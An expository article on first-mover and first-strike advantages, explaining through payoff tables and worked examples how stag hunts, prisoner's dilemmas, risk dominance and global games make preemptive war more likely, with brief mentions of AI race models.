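# First-Mover Advantage, Preemption and the Reversal of Risk Dominance

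## Waiting or striking first: the basic game

A first-mover advantage is any gain from obtaining, deploying or using a capability before a rival does. A first-strike advantage is the narrower military case, the gain from attacking first instead of being attacked first. When that gain is large, two parties who both prefer peace can still end up fighting, because each fears that the other is about to attack. Waiting can then lose its "risk dominance", meaning that it is no longer the safer choice.

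The economist Thomas Schelling studied the problem for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asked whether two perfectly rational players could be trapped by their expectations about each other. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may suspect that the householder means to shoot, and so shoot first. It is just as dangerous if the burglar thinks the householder suspects him. Whoever fires can claim self-defence, and may well be sincere.

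The same game can arise without guns. Schelling pointed out that two business partners face the same payoffs if each could run off with the joint assets, and that gangsters under police pressure are in much the same position, each wondering who will talk.

### Four payoffs

In the basic game, the householder and the burglar each choose to wait or to strike without seeing the other's choice. The householder's payoff is P if both wait, F if only he strikes, W if both strike, and S if only the burglar strikes. The burglar has four corresponding payoffs, which equal the householder's if the game is symmetric.

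| Householder's payoff | Burglar waits | Burglar strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Householder waits | P | S |
| Householder strikes | F | W |

The letters F, W and S come from *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008), which assumes that F > W > S whatever weapons the two sides hold. This ordering formally expresses the first-strike advantage. In the paper, the predatory incentive is F minus P, what a player gains by attacking a rival that is waiting. The preemptive incentive is W minus S, what a player gains by attacking a rival that is also attacking. A householder who wishes nobody harm has a negative predatory incentive but still has a positive preemptive one.

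The payoffs must reflect preferences among gambles as well as the ranking of outcomes. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, set this requirement for a similar table in which the United States and the Soviet Union each choose "Wait" or "Strike". On such a scale, a player values a certain payoff of 2 exactly as much as an even chance of 4 or 0. Weighing a small chance of disaster against a large chance of peace requires this property.

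P is the total value of lasting peace. In the model of Chassang and Padro i Miquel, the two sides face the same choice in every period until at least one attacks. If one period of peace is worth π and each side values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, lasting peace is worth π + δπ + δ²π + …, which adds up to π/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, that is ten times the value of a single period. F, W and S likewise cover everything that follows once the fighting has begun.

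### Three games from the same table

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which every choice is a best reply to the others. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) sets out the usual argument for it. Suppose all the players knew a theory of rational play that specified a choice for each of them. If those choices were not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would do better by ignoring the theory, so the theory would defeat itself. The argument doesn't settle which equilibrium the theory should specify when a game has several, as the burglar's game does.

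Schelling gave it these numbers: P = 1, F = 0.5, W = 0 and S = −0.5. If the burglar waits, the householder gets 1 by waiting and 0.5 by shooting, so he waits. If the burglar shoots, the householder gets −0.5 by waiting and 0 by shooting, so he shoots. Both waiting is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both shooting. (There is one more, in which each man picks at random with just the odds that leave the other indifferent.)

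Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can run off after a rabbit. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied it to states. Each state likes mutual disarmament best (P), then being armed while the others are not (F), then an arms competition (W), and least of all being disarmed among armed neighbours (S).

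If F in Schelling's example rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each player now does better by striking, whatever the other does, so both strike and get 0, although both would have got 1 by waiting. Jervis noted that players in a prisoner's dilemma have both offensive and defensive reasons to defect, whereas players in a stag hunt have only defensive ones. He added that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can look much like a stag hunt. This follows from the sum for P, since a surprise attack may be worth more than one period of peace but less than a lasting peace.

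If W also falls, from 0 to −1, the game becomes chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves. A double strike is now the worst outcome for both players, so a player who is sure that the other will strike does best to wait. In equilibrium, one side strikes and the other waits.

| Order of payoffs | Game | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|
| P above F, W above S | Stag hunt | Both wait, or both strike |
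| F above P, W above S | Prisoner's dilemma | Both strike |
| F above P, S above W | Chicken | One strikes and the other waits |
| P above F, S above W | No common name | Both wait |

Fear of attack has opposite effects in chicken and the stag hunt. A player who expects an attack backs down in chicken but strikes first in a stag hunt. Frightening the other side may therefore be sound policy in chicken, but in a stag hunt it can cause a war that both sides hoped to avoid.

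It is often unclear, even to real rivals themselves, which game they are playing. Ellsberg warned against assuming that P exceeded F for the Soviet Union merely because both superpowers had nuclear weapons. He cited the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who had argued that American retaliatory forces might be so vulnerable to surprise that a Soviet first strike would harm the Soviet Union less than past wars had, and that peace could look very bad in abnormal times.

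A planner can also misread the game by leaving out one of its cells. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to keep its existing position, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. He therefore favoured building. He did not consider P, the case in which neither country built a railway.

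### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a stag hunt both equilibria are self-enforcing, so choosing between them requires another criterion. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two in a 1988 book. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that every player prefers to the others. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that players lose more by abandoning. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, it is the equilibrium where both players choose the action that has the higher expected payoff when the other player is equally likely to choose either action.

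The two criteria can point to different equilibria. Van Damme works with a stag hunt whose payoffs, in the present notation, are P = 4, F = 3, W = 2 and S = 0. Both waiting is payoff-dominant, since 4 is more than 2. But if a player has no idea what the other will do and gives each action a probability of one half, waiting yields an average of 2 (4 or 0) and striking an average of 2.5 (3 or 2), so both striking is risk-dominant. A player should wait only if he thinks the other will wait with a probability of at least two thirds, so the striking threshold, the probability of attack above which striking is better, is one third.

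The general test compares what a player loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium. A player who strikes when the other waits loses P − F, here 1. A player who waits when the other strikes loses W − S, here 2. The equilibrium with the larger loss is risk-dominant. If the two players have different payoffs, Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium and compare the products. With Schelling's numbers for the burglar, both losses are 0.5, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

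Theorists have disagreed about which criterion a rational player should follow. Schelling in effect assumed payoff dominance. He supposed that if both players see that holding fire is best for both, they will hold fire, though he conceded that this was doubtful when P was only slightly greater than F. Harsanyi and Selten also ranked payoff dominance first, but Van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing, and Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. Models in which players learn by trial and occasionally make mistakes also support risk dominance. In these models, the risk-dominant equilibrium tends to survive in the long run because it takes more mistakes to dislodge it.

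Talking beforehand may not help the players, for a reason that the game theorist Robert Aumann gave and van Damme repeats. The player with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 wants the other to wait, whatever he intends to do himself. If he intends to wait, he then gets 4 instead of 0. If he intends to strike, he gets 3 instead of 2. He will promise peace in both cases, so the promise carries no information. The same is true of any stag hunt with a first-strike advantage.

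In theory, players may coordinate better by watching each other prepare than by talking. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, studies stag hunts in which every action takes preparation and each player gets an imperfect view of the other's preparations in time to change plans. As that view becomes more accurate and easier to get, and provided that players make occasional small mistakes, the probability of the payoff-dominant outcome approaches one in every equilibrium, even where the safe, low-paying equilibrium is risk-dominant. This matters more for armies, which usually have to move many troops and supplies before they can attack, than for the two men downstairs, whose preparations were over when they picked up their guns.

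### Preemption, prevention and racing

A first strike can be preemptive or preventive. A state attacks preemptively because it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *Striking First*, a RAND study of 2006, treats preemption as a preference for going first over going second, and prevention as a preference for fighting now over fighting later. It considers preemption very rare, and its standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Its examples of prevention are Israel's raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq in 1981 and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The US government blurred the distinction in its National Security Strategy of 2002, which used "preemptive" for strikes against threats that were not yet imminent. The distinction matters legally because international law accepts truly preemptive attacks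 as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive ones.

In the payoff table, preemption belongs to the column in which the other side strikes, because the attacker expects a blow and prefers W to S. Prevention belongs to the column in which the other side waits, where P has lost value because waiting now means facing a stronger rival later. Jervis argues that this can happen even between contented states, because no government can bind its successors and a neighbour that is satisfied today may want something different in ten years. Proof that a state has no plans to attack this week may calm a preemptive attacker, but it does much less to calm a preventive one, who worries about what the state will be able to do later.

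The payoffs are political as well as military. In October 1973 Israel decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt because, according to *Striking First*, the political costs outweighed a considerable military advantage.

A race to obtain a capability need not involve an attack. Each side chooses to hold back or press on, and the same four payoffs apply: P if both hold back, F for pressing on alone, W if both press on, and S for holding back while the rival obtains the capability. The stag hunt that Jervis describes is such a race, because defecting in it means building up arms. A race may end in an attack, either by a winner that uses what it has built or by the side that is behind, striking before the leader finishes, but attacking is a later decision with its own payoffs.

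How hard a state should race depends on what the winner could do with its lead. A decisive capability is a weapon, technology or position that lets its first holder impose terms on the others. The lead must last long enough to be used, and the others must be unable to absorb the blow and answer it. The same weapon can therefore be decisive against one rival and useless against another that has a second-strike force, which can survive an attack and retaliate. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how dangerous a Soviet lead would be, and so about the size of S. According to Jervis, opponents thought the American margin of safety so wide that even a Soviet lead would not endanger the country, while advocates thought catastrophe all but certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

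A decisive capability that is thirty years away gives nobody much reason to hurry. Once it is within reach, an attack using it could come soon, and an ambiguous movement by the other side may be the start of one. A rival may also soon acquire the capability, so the chance to prevent that may be about to disappear. *Striking First* reports that some legal scholars would allow a state to attack when it is about to lose the ability to forestall a threat, even if the enemy's own attack is not yet imminent; the study's example is the Osirak raid. A government is unsure about a distant threat mainly because the future is still open. As the threat gets closer, the main reason becomes poor intelligence, since the rival may already have decided what to do without the government knowing its decision.

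## How a larger first-strike advantage makes waiting the riskier choice

In a stag hunt, a player who knows what the other will do has an easy decision, which is to do the same. Usually, though, the player can only guess. Let p be the probability, in this player's judgement, that the other side will strike. Waiting is then worth (1 − p)P + pS on average, and striking is worth (1 − p)F + pW. Striking is better when

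p(W − S) > (1 − p)(P − F).

On the left is what the player saves by striking if the attack does come, multiplied by the chance that it comes. On the right is what the player throws away by attacking a rival that would have kept the peace, multiplied by the chance of that. The two sides balance at the striking threshold:

p* = (P − F) / ((P − F) + (W − S)).

If P − F is larger than W − S, p* is above one half and waiting is risk-dominant, but if P − F is smaller, striking is risk-dominant.

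### A worked example

Suppose that lasting peace is worth 10 to each side and that a war which both start at once is worth 0. Let a stand for the first-strike advantage, and set F = 2 + a and S = −a. Each extra point of a takes one point from the victim and gives it to the attacker. So P − F is 8 − a, W − S is a, and the two always add up to 8. The threshold becomes

p* = (8 − a) / 8.

Every extra point of advantage lowers it by 12.5 percentage points.

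| a | F | S | P − F | W − S | p* | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | Waiting |
| 6 | 8 | −6 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 | Striking |
| 7.6 | 9.6 | −7.6 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 0.05 | Striking |

When a is 2, a player should wait unless it thinks the chance of an attack is at least 75%. When a is 7.6, a 5% chance is enough to justify striking. If a government is 90% sure its rival will wait, an a of 2 gives it an average payoff of 8.8 from waiting and only 3.6 from striking. Raising a to 7.6 changes these payoffs to 8.24 and 8.64, so the government does better to attack even though it thinks its rival will probably wait.

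Waiting is risk-dominant when a is below 4. Between 4 and 8, the game is still a stag hunt and mutual waiting is still an equilibrium, but striking is risk-dominant. At a = 8, F equals P, and above that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. For example, when a is 9, F is 11 and the formula gives a negative threshold, so waiting is never the better choice, however much one side trusts the other.

Through all of this, two players who wait get 10 each and two players who strike get nothing. Up to a = 8, mutual peace is also the best thing that can happen to either of them. Nobody has to become greedier or think less of peace for the safer choice to change. The same leaders with the same aims could go from the top row of the table to the bottom one because engineers had built a faster missile. (Whether players will in fact make the risk-dominant choice is a further question, and the answer depends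 on what small doubts do to their reasoning.)

Each side acts on the first-strike advantage it believes exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses the fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make a disarming first strike possible. It reports arguments that countermeasures or espionage would cancel any such advantage, but adds that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to strike in a crisis. In the example, if the true value of a is 2 but both governments believe it is 7.6, they will behave as in the bottom row.

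### Temptation and fear can move separately

The example raises the attacker's gain and the victim's loss together, but a new weapon may change one much more than the other. At a = 2, F is 4, S is −2 and the threshold is 0.75. If S alone falls to −6, the threshold drops to 0.5. If S falls to −114, the threshold drops to 0.05, the same as in the bottom row of the table, although a successful attacker gains no more than before. Lowering S alone can push the threshold as close to zero as one likes, but it can never turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because F stays below P.

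The effect also works in reverse. With a at 6, F is 8 and S is −6. Suppose both sides then disperse and shelter their forces, so that the victim of a surprise attack gets −1 instead of −6, and assume F stays at 8. The threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.67. Attacking a peaceful rival yields the same payoff as before, but each side has much less reason to fear waiting.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel show why this distinction matters for deterrence. If both sides know the payoffs exactly, peace is a possible equilibrium whenever F is no greater than P, however much the victim of a first strike would lose. Once each side is even slightly unsure how the other sees the situation, equally armed rivals can sustain peace only if P − F exceeds W − S. More weapons on both sides make every kind of war worse, so F, W and S all fall. The fall in F helps keep the peace, but if S falls much faster than W,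 the extra weapons also increase the incentive to preempt.

The second effect can outweigh the first, as an invented example shows. With a = 2 again, suppose a new weapon lowers F from 4 to 3, W from 0 to −1 and S from −2 to −12. Attacking a peaceful rival yields less than before, yet the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.39. Now suppose weapons become so destructive that F is −48, W is −50 and S is −51. Going first then hardly matters, and the threshold rises to 0.98. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could reconcile two common views: that nuclear weapons helped to prevent a direct clash in the Cold War, and that the spread of semi-automatic weapons has fuelled civil wars in Africa.

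A similar effect can make unequal rivals safer than equal ones. For equal rivals with a at 6, the two products that decide risk dominance are 2 × 2 = 4 for P − F and 6 × 6 = 36 for W − S, so striking is risk-dominant by a wide margin. If one side is far stronger, it loses little by going second and its weak rival gains little by going first, so W − S might be 1 for each. P − F might be 9 for the weak side and 1 for the strong side, which is then more tempted to attack than either equal rival was. The products are now 9 for P − F and 1 for W − S, so waiting is risk-dominant. The weak side must still keep enough weapons to hold the strong side's F below P.

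In a race to build a capability, the winner's prize plays much the same role as the parameter *a*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Its variables include the size of the winner's advantage, the gap between the leader and the laggard, and the harm from a system that nobody controls, which can outweigh the benefits of winning. In the notation used here, a high enough expected harm from losing control keeps F below P however large the prize, and a self-interested state then has a reason to pause if it expects its rival to pause too.

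### When no peaceful deal will hold

So far the value of peace has been fixed, but real rivals can change it by offering each other better terms. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that a large enough first-strike advantage can rule out every deal that would keep both rivals from attacking.

Suppose two states, North and South, disagree over something worth 1 in total, which the winner of a war would take whole. A deal gives North a share x and South the rest. War costs North c and South d. North wins with probability q₁ if it strikes first and with the lower probability q₂ if South does. North can expect q₁ − c from a surprise attack, so it will keep the deal only if x is larger than that. South can expect 1 − q₂ − d from its own surprise attack, so it will keep the deal only if x is smaller than q₂ + d. Some value of x satisfies both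 states only if

q₁ − q₂ < c + d.

A peaceful deal can hold only if striking first raises the chance of winning by less than the two sides' combined costs of war.

Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 and the two sides are evenly matched if they attack simultaneously. The last column of the payoff table below gives the payoffs for an even split, with P = 0.5, W = 0.4, F = q₁ − 0.1 and S = q₂ − 0.1.

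| North's chance if it strikes first | North's chance if it strikes second | Shares for North that both sides would keep to | p* with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.6 |
| 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.2 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | None | None (both prefer to strike) |

Even in the last row, both states prefer some agreements to fighting. An even split gives each 0.5, while a war they start together gives each 0.4. But either could get 0.55 by attacking a rival that kept the agreement, and nobody can enforce it.

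The danger is easier to miss in the middle row, where a fair deal exists and each state would honour it if it were sure the other would too. Yet either state should attack if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that the other won't. Waiting stops being the safer choice when q₁ − q₂ passes 0.1, and the last workable deal disappears at 0.2, which is twice as high, just as a = 8 is twice a = 4. A negotiator who checks only whether an acceptable deal exists will therefore notice the danger late.

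Fearon compares the extreme case to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Expecting to meet every day can make peace more valuable to them, but it doesn't create the threat of retaliation that usually deters cheating in repeated games, because the victim would be dead.

But Fearon doubted that this extreme case had caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, he found none who reasoned that one side would attack whatever settlement the diplomats reached. They had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages make other causes of war worse. They narrow the range of workable deals, so an indivisible issue or a failed bluff is more likely to leave the two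 sides with nothing to agree on. Powell (2006) treats first-strike advantages as one of several commitment problems in which large, rapid shifts of power can cause war.

Fearon was also sceptical of the stag hunt. He thought it far-fetched that two states which both wanted peace, and had no other quarrel, would fail to reach it by talking, and he cited an earlier article by Robert Powell that denied any spiral of mutual fear between rational adversaries. The objection has some force when p* is high, because a little reassurance is then enough. It is weaker when p* is 0.05, because each side must be more than 95% sure the other will not attack, and Aumann's argument about empty promises applies to anything they tell each other.

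### Why a first-mover advantage can lead to chicken instead

In the worked example, a likelier attack always makes striking more attractive, but this needn't be true of every first-mover advantage. It holds only if the preemptive incentive, W − S, is larger than the predatory one, F − P. Economists then call the players' actions strategic complements. If F − P is larger, the actions are strategic substitutes, and each side is more inclined to strike when it expects the other to wait, as in chicken. The sign of the denominator of p* shows which difference is larger. It is positive when the actions are complements, and in the example the denominator is always 8.

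Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, work out which case applies when two sides dispute a piece of territory. Each side decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to leave things as they are or to challenge by sending in its army to occupy a larger share. Neither knows how much the other would gain or lose from the challenge itself, which may win support at home or bring foreign sanctions. If both challenge, they fight. If only one does, the other can concede or fight, and in a fight the challenger has the better chance of winning because it moved first.

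A larger first-mover advantage has two opposite effects in this model. It increases what a side loses by holding back while its rival advances, which pushes both sides towards preemption. It also increases what a side gains by advancing on a rival that holds back, which pushes the game towards chicken. Baliga and Sjöström analyse the case where the sides start out equal and each cares more about keeping its own land than about taking the same amount from its neighbour. They find that the fear of loss prevails if the first-mover advantage is large and the cost of conflict is small. Otherwise, the game is chicken.

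The conditions can be quite demanding. Suppose the value of territory grows with the square root of the share held, so that half is worth about 0.71 if the whole is worth 1. Mutual fear is then possible only if the cost of conflict is below about 0.21. At a cost of 0.1, moving first must raise a side's chance of winning from 50% to about 79% before fear takes over. If each extra piece of land is instead worth more than the last, perhaps because national prestige requires the whole territory, the model always produces a game of chicken.

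A higher cost of conflict can make conflict more likely. While the cost is fairly low, raising it makes the side that moves second willing to concede more, so a challenger stands to gain more. A further increase makes challengers more cautious only once the second mover would already concede everything. Baliga and Sjöström think this may help explain why there were so many provocations and proxy wars during the Cold War. They mention Khrushchev's support for the Cuban revolution in 1960, which he apparently gave because he believed the United States would back down.

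These results depend on the victim having time to give way. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that if the players feared surprise attacks that led automatically to war, a high cost of conflict together with a large first-mover advantage could still produce mutual fear. If the first side to hold a decisive capability uses it to issue demands, the rival can concede, and the contest may look like chicken. But if its first use disables the rival without warning, the rival has no chance to concede, and the burglar's problem returns.

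A good missile defence might even turn chicken into a stag hunt by making war less damaging to both sides. If it did, the two sides would face a problem of mutual fear rather than a test of nerve, and a government that kept trying to look tough would frighten a rival it needed to calm.

### Whether a stronger offence has meant more war and lower welfare

If large offensive advantages make waiting riskier, wars should be more common in periods when the offence is stronger. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, compared this prediction with the record of wars between European states. He took long wars of attrition between roughly equal opponents as evidence of a strong defence, and short wars with decisive battles as evidence of a strong offence. By that measure, the defence was stronger from 1648 to 1789 than from 1815 to 1914, yet the earlier period had more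 wars, and they were bloodier on average.

Some of the evidence fits the usual view better. States that share a border have fought each other much more often than states further apart, and distance favours the defender. The great powers have also kept the peace since they acquired nuclear weapons, which favour the defence if each side can retaliate after an attack. But Fearon found the reverse of what the usual view predicts for changes in military technology and organisation, which are the main point at issue.

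His explanation is that a strong offence makes the outcome of war more extreme. An eighteenth-century king could fight for a border province with little risk of losing his throne. After Napoleon and the mass army, a ruler who went to war was more likely to win or lose everything, and even greedy rulers hesitate to risk their regimes. This lowers F in the payoff table for anyone who cares mainly about survival, because the side that attacks first may still lose. Governments that understand the danger may also build arrangements to contain it, so a dangerous technology could coincide with peace. Fearon suggests reading the Concert of Europe, the great powers' system of consultation after 1815, partly in this way.

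The test is rough. A century with few wars provides little evidence of the offence's strength, and governments may fight only the wars they expect to be short. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera reviewed the period after 1815 and reached the opposite conclusion. He counted diplomacy as part of the balance, so Britain's readiness to oppose any aggressor strengthened the defence. Fearon objected that this comes close to saying that war is less likely when states try to avoid it.

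He also warned against confusing a strong offence with a strong attacker. In the 1930s Germany learned to use tanks before its neighbours did. If Germany would have fought just as well when attacked, the tanks made it more powerful without making a first strike more important. Only an advantage that goes to whichever side moves first raises *a* for both players.

More war might not mean lower welfare. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that as the offence grows stronger, states first become worse off and then better off again. A 2024 version of the paper keeps this conclusion. In their model, two identical states repeatedly choose how much to spend on arms and then whether to attack, until war breaks out. War eliminates the loser, and the winner never has to arm again.

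When the defence is very strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack, and both states do well. As the offence improves, each needs a larger and more expensive army to deter the other. Eventually neither can afford one large enough, and war follows. Once attackers have the advantage, further improvements in the offence make going first matter more than having an extra division, so each state spends less on arms and the fighting is more likely to end quickly. States are worst off in the middle of the range, where peace requires heavy arming and any wars are long and destructive.

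Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with Napoleon's campaigns. He invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and took Vienna in just over two months. The next year he took Berlin 19 days after invading Prussia with 160,000. He gathered 685,000 men for his 1812 invasion of Russia, where distance and poor farmland favoured the defenders, and it became the deadliest campaign of his career. The comparison fits the model, though these countries differed in many other ways.

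The rising side of the U depends on the war ending the rivalry permanently. With only two states, conquest does this, and nobody has to pay for deterrence again. Bressler and colleagues cite Japan, which became peaceful and prosperous after conquest unified it around 1600, following more than a century of civil war. If a third power had to arm against the winner, much of the gain would be lost. Bressler and colleagues also urge caution, because a strong defence is still best and because leaders have often expected quick victories but got years of attrition, as Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980.

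The model also has a case in which war is so costly that even certain victory is worse than peace. Bressler and colleagues conclude that attacking is then never the best reply, however strong the offence. That is correct if the rival waits, but if the rival is attacking, striking back at once is still the better reply under their payoffs when the offence has the advantage and winning is worth more than being eliminated. The incentive to preempt therefore remains even when F is smaller than P.

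Their welfare calculation also leaves out this incentive. They assume that states reach the peaceful equilibrium when peace and war are both equilibria, and that each state arms just enough to make a planned attack no better than peace. The gap between P and F is then close to zero. If the offence has the advantage, the striking threshold is also close to zero, so the peace they describe would survive only between states with almost no doubts about each other.

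## Why a small doubt about the other side can be enough

When a is 6 and peace is worth 10 to each side, the threshold for striking is 0.25, so a government that sees a 20% chance of attack should wait. But its rival is making the same calculation, and might attack just because it fears being attacked. The true chance of attack would then be higher than 20%, perhaps high enough to pass the 25% threshold and lead the first government to strike. In 1958 Schelling asked whether two rational players could turn a small initial chance of attack into a large one just by thinking about each other's fears.

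### Schelling's all-or-nothing answer

Schelling first tried a chain of probabilities: the chance that the burglar simply prefers to shoot, the chance that he thinks the householder prefers to, the chance that he thinks the householder thinks this of him, and so on. He dropped the idea because each probability was a separate guess, unconnected to the one before. The chain could extend only as far as the player could keep guessing.

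He then gave each player a chance, known to both, of attacking even when he should not. A player might do so out of madness, by mistake or from a taste for war that the payoffs left out. Take the burglar's payoffs (1 for peace, 0.5 for shooting first, 0 if both shoot, −0.5 for being shot) and a chance of 0.2 on each side. If the other man means to wait, a player can expect 0.64 from deciding to wait and 0.4 from attacking. Both therefore decide to wait, and the chance that each attacks stays at 0.2. If the burglar's chance is 0.8 instead, the householder can expect −0.14 from deciding to wait and 0.1 from attacking, so he attacks. The burglar expects this and attacks too.

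With these payoffs, the switch comes when the chance of a mad attack is 0.5, the threshold for striking. War is certain above that threshold. Below it, the chance of a mad attack isn't enough by itself to make either man shoot, so neither has a sane attack to fear, and the rest of the chain adds nothing to the initial danger. Schelling got the same result when the players moved in turn.

Schelling found a gradual build-up of alarm only when he stopped assuming that each side makes a clear decision. A householder who becomes more likely to shoot as he gets more nervous can alarm a burglar who reacts in the same way, and each round of alarm adds to the danger. Schelling then looked for a rational counterpart to nerves and found it in the errors of warning systems. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, a history that draws on interviews with Schelling, argues that the game disappointed him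 and that he went back to the mathematics of his youth, when as a Keynesian economist he had modelled quantities that raise or lower each other until they settle. He now modelled the two sides' chances of attack in the same way.

### How fear spreads when governments differ

Apart from the risk of madness, Schelling's players knew exactly what peace was worth to each other. Suppose they don't. Keep a at 6, so that F is 8, W is 0 and S is −6, but let peace be worth anything from 7 to 12 to each side, with every value equally likely. Each government knows its own value and not its rival's. If it values peace at v and sees a chance p of attack, it should strike when

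v < 8 + 6p / (1 − p).

A government that values peace at less than 8 strikes whatever it expects the other side to do, and one type in five is like this. Every government can work this out, so it expects at least a 20% chance of being attacked. At that risk, any government that values peace at less than 9.5 does better by striking, and half of all types are below that cut-off. But if half of all types strike, the cut-off rises to 14, which is more than any type values peace, so every type strikes.

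| Chance of attack | Who strikes | Share of types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Those who value peace below 8 | 20% |
| 20% | Those below 9.5 | 50% |
| 50% | Everyone (the cut-off is 14) | 100% |

All of this reasoning happens in the two capitals before either side has moved. It is the gradual build-up that Schelling was looking for, and it requires neither nervous leaders nor faulty radar. If every sane government valued peace at 10, the same one-in-five risk would persuade none of them, because 20% is below the 25% needed. Here it persuades even a government that values peace at 12, because there are governments at every level in between, and each fears those that value peace less.

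When a is 2, the fear doesn't spread. F is now 4, so nobody wants to attack a peaceful rival, but suppose the same fifth attack anyway for reasons of their own. The most easily frightened of the others values peace at 8. It would join in only if the chance of being attacked were at least two-thirds, and that chance is only one-fifth.

The initial group can be far smaller than a fifth. When a is 5.1, only types below 7.1 strike regardless, and they make up 2% of all types. The share that strikes then grows to 4%, 6%, 9%, 12%, 16%, 21%, 30%, 45%, 84% and finally 100%. When a is 4.9, no type strikes regardless, so the process never starts and both sides can wait.

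Governments that would never strike can slow the spread. Schelling mentioned this possibility in a footnote, where the burglar may have wet ammunition and the householder may know it. But it takes a great many such governments. When a is 6, if half of all governments were unable to strike, the other half would all still strike. If 60% were unable to, the spread would stop with 20% striking.

Doubt about only one side may not be enough to make both sides strike. Suppose everyone knows that South values peace at 10, while North's value remains secret. South sees a 20% chance that North is a born attacker, which is below its 25% threshold for striking, so it can wait. North can work this out, so all its types that value peace above 8 can wait too. But if everyone knew that South valued peace at only 9, its threshold would be 14%. South would then strike, and so would every type of North.

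Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, give an exact condition for this kind of spread in an arms race. A government that stays unarmed beside an armed rival loses d. Governments differ in their costs of acquiring new weapons, in money or otherwise, and a few have costs so low that they always arm. However rare those few are, every government arms if, for each possible cost c, the share of governments with costs of c or less is at least c/d. Suppose d is 100 and costs are distributed evenly from 0 to 90. Half of all governments then have costs below 45, which is more than the 45% required, and the condition also holds at every other cost. If instead only 5% of governments had costs below 70, where the condition requires 70%, the spread would stop because too few governments would have costs low enough for it to continue.

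Jervis thought that spirals of fear arise partly because leaders do not understand them, but leaders in these models act on the spiral even though they understand it perfectly.

### Almost knowing the payoffs

Rivals may also be unsure about something that affects them both, such as how much trade will result from peace. Global games model this kind of doubt. The payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small private error.

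Suppose a is still 6, but peace is worth the same to both sides, and each side knows that value only to within 0.05. A government that estimates the value at below 8 strikes. One that estimates it at exactly 8 thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, so it sees at least an even chance of attack. At even odds, waiting is better only if P − F exceeds W − S, which requires peace to be worth more than 14. This government therefore strikes too, and so do governments with slightly higher estimates.

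That raises the cut-off a little. A government at the new cut-off also sees a 50% chance that its rival's estimate is lower than its own, and peace is still worth far less than 14, so the cut-off rises again. This continues until the cut-off reaches 14.

Two governments that both estimate 10 will therefore strike, even though each is certain that peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack and that the other knows this. Each must allow that its rival's estimate could be as low as 9.9. A rival with that estimate would have to allow for one of 9.8, and about twenty such steps lead down to 8, where governments strike whatever they expect the other to do. These steps spell out Schelling's endless chain of reasoning. Smaller errors mean more steps, but the steps still lead to 8.

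In general the cut-off stops at F + W − S, which is 2 + 2a in the running example. When a is 2, it stops at 6, so two governments that estimate 10 can wait. It reaches 10 when a is 4, the value at which striking becomes risk-dominant.

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives the general result for games with two players and two actions. Players who repeatedly rule out inferior strategies end up with the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink towards zero. The full result requires that one action is always best at one end of the range of games and the other action is always best at the other end. In the burglar's game, shooting is always best at one end, but standing still is never always best, because however valuable peace is, it is better to shoot at a man who is shooting. A small error can therefore rule out peace when a is 6, but not war when a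 is 2.

Cabinets may not reason through twenty steps of "they think that we think", but Morris and Shin (2000) argue in *Global Games* that they don't have to. In the simplest cases, a player reaches the same choice by assuming that the other is equally likely to take either action and picking the better reply, which is also the test for risk dominance.

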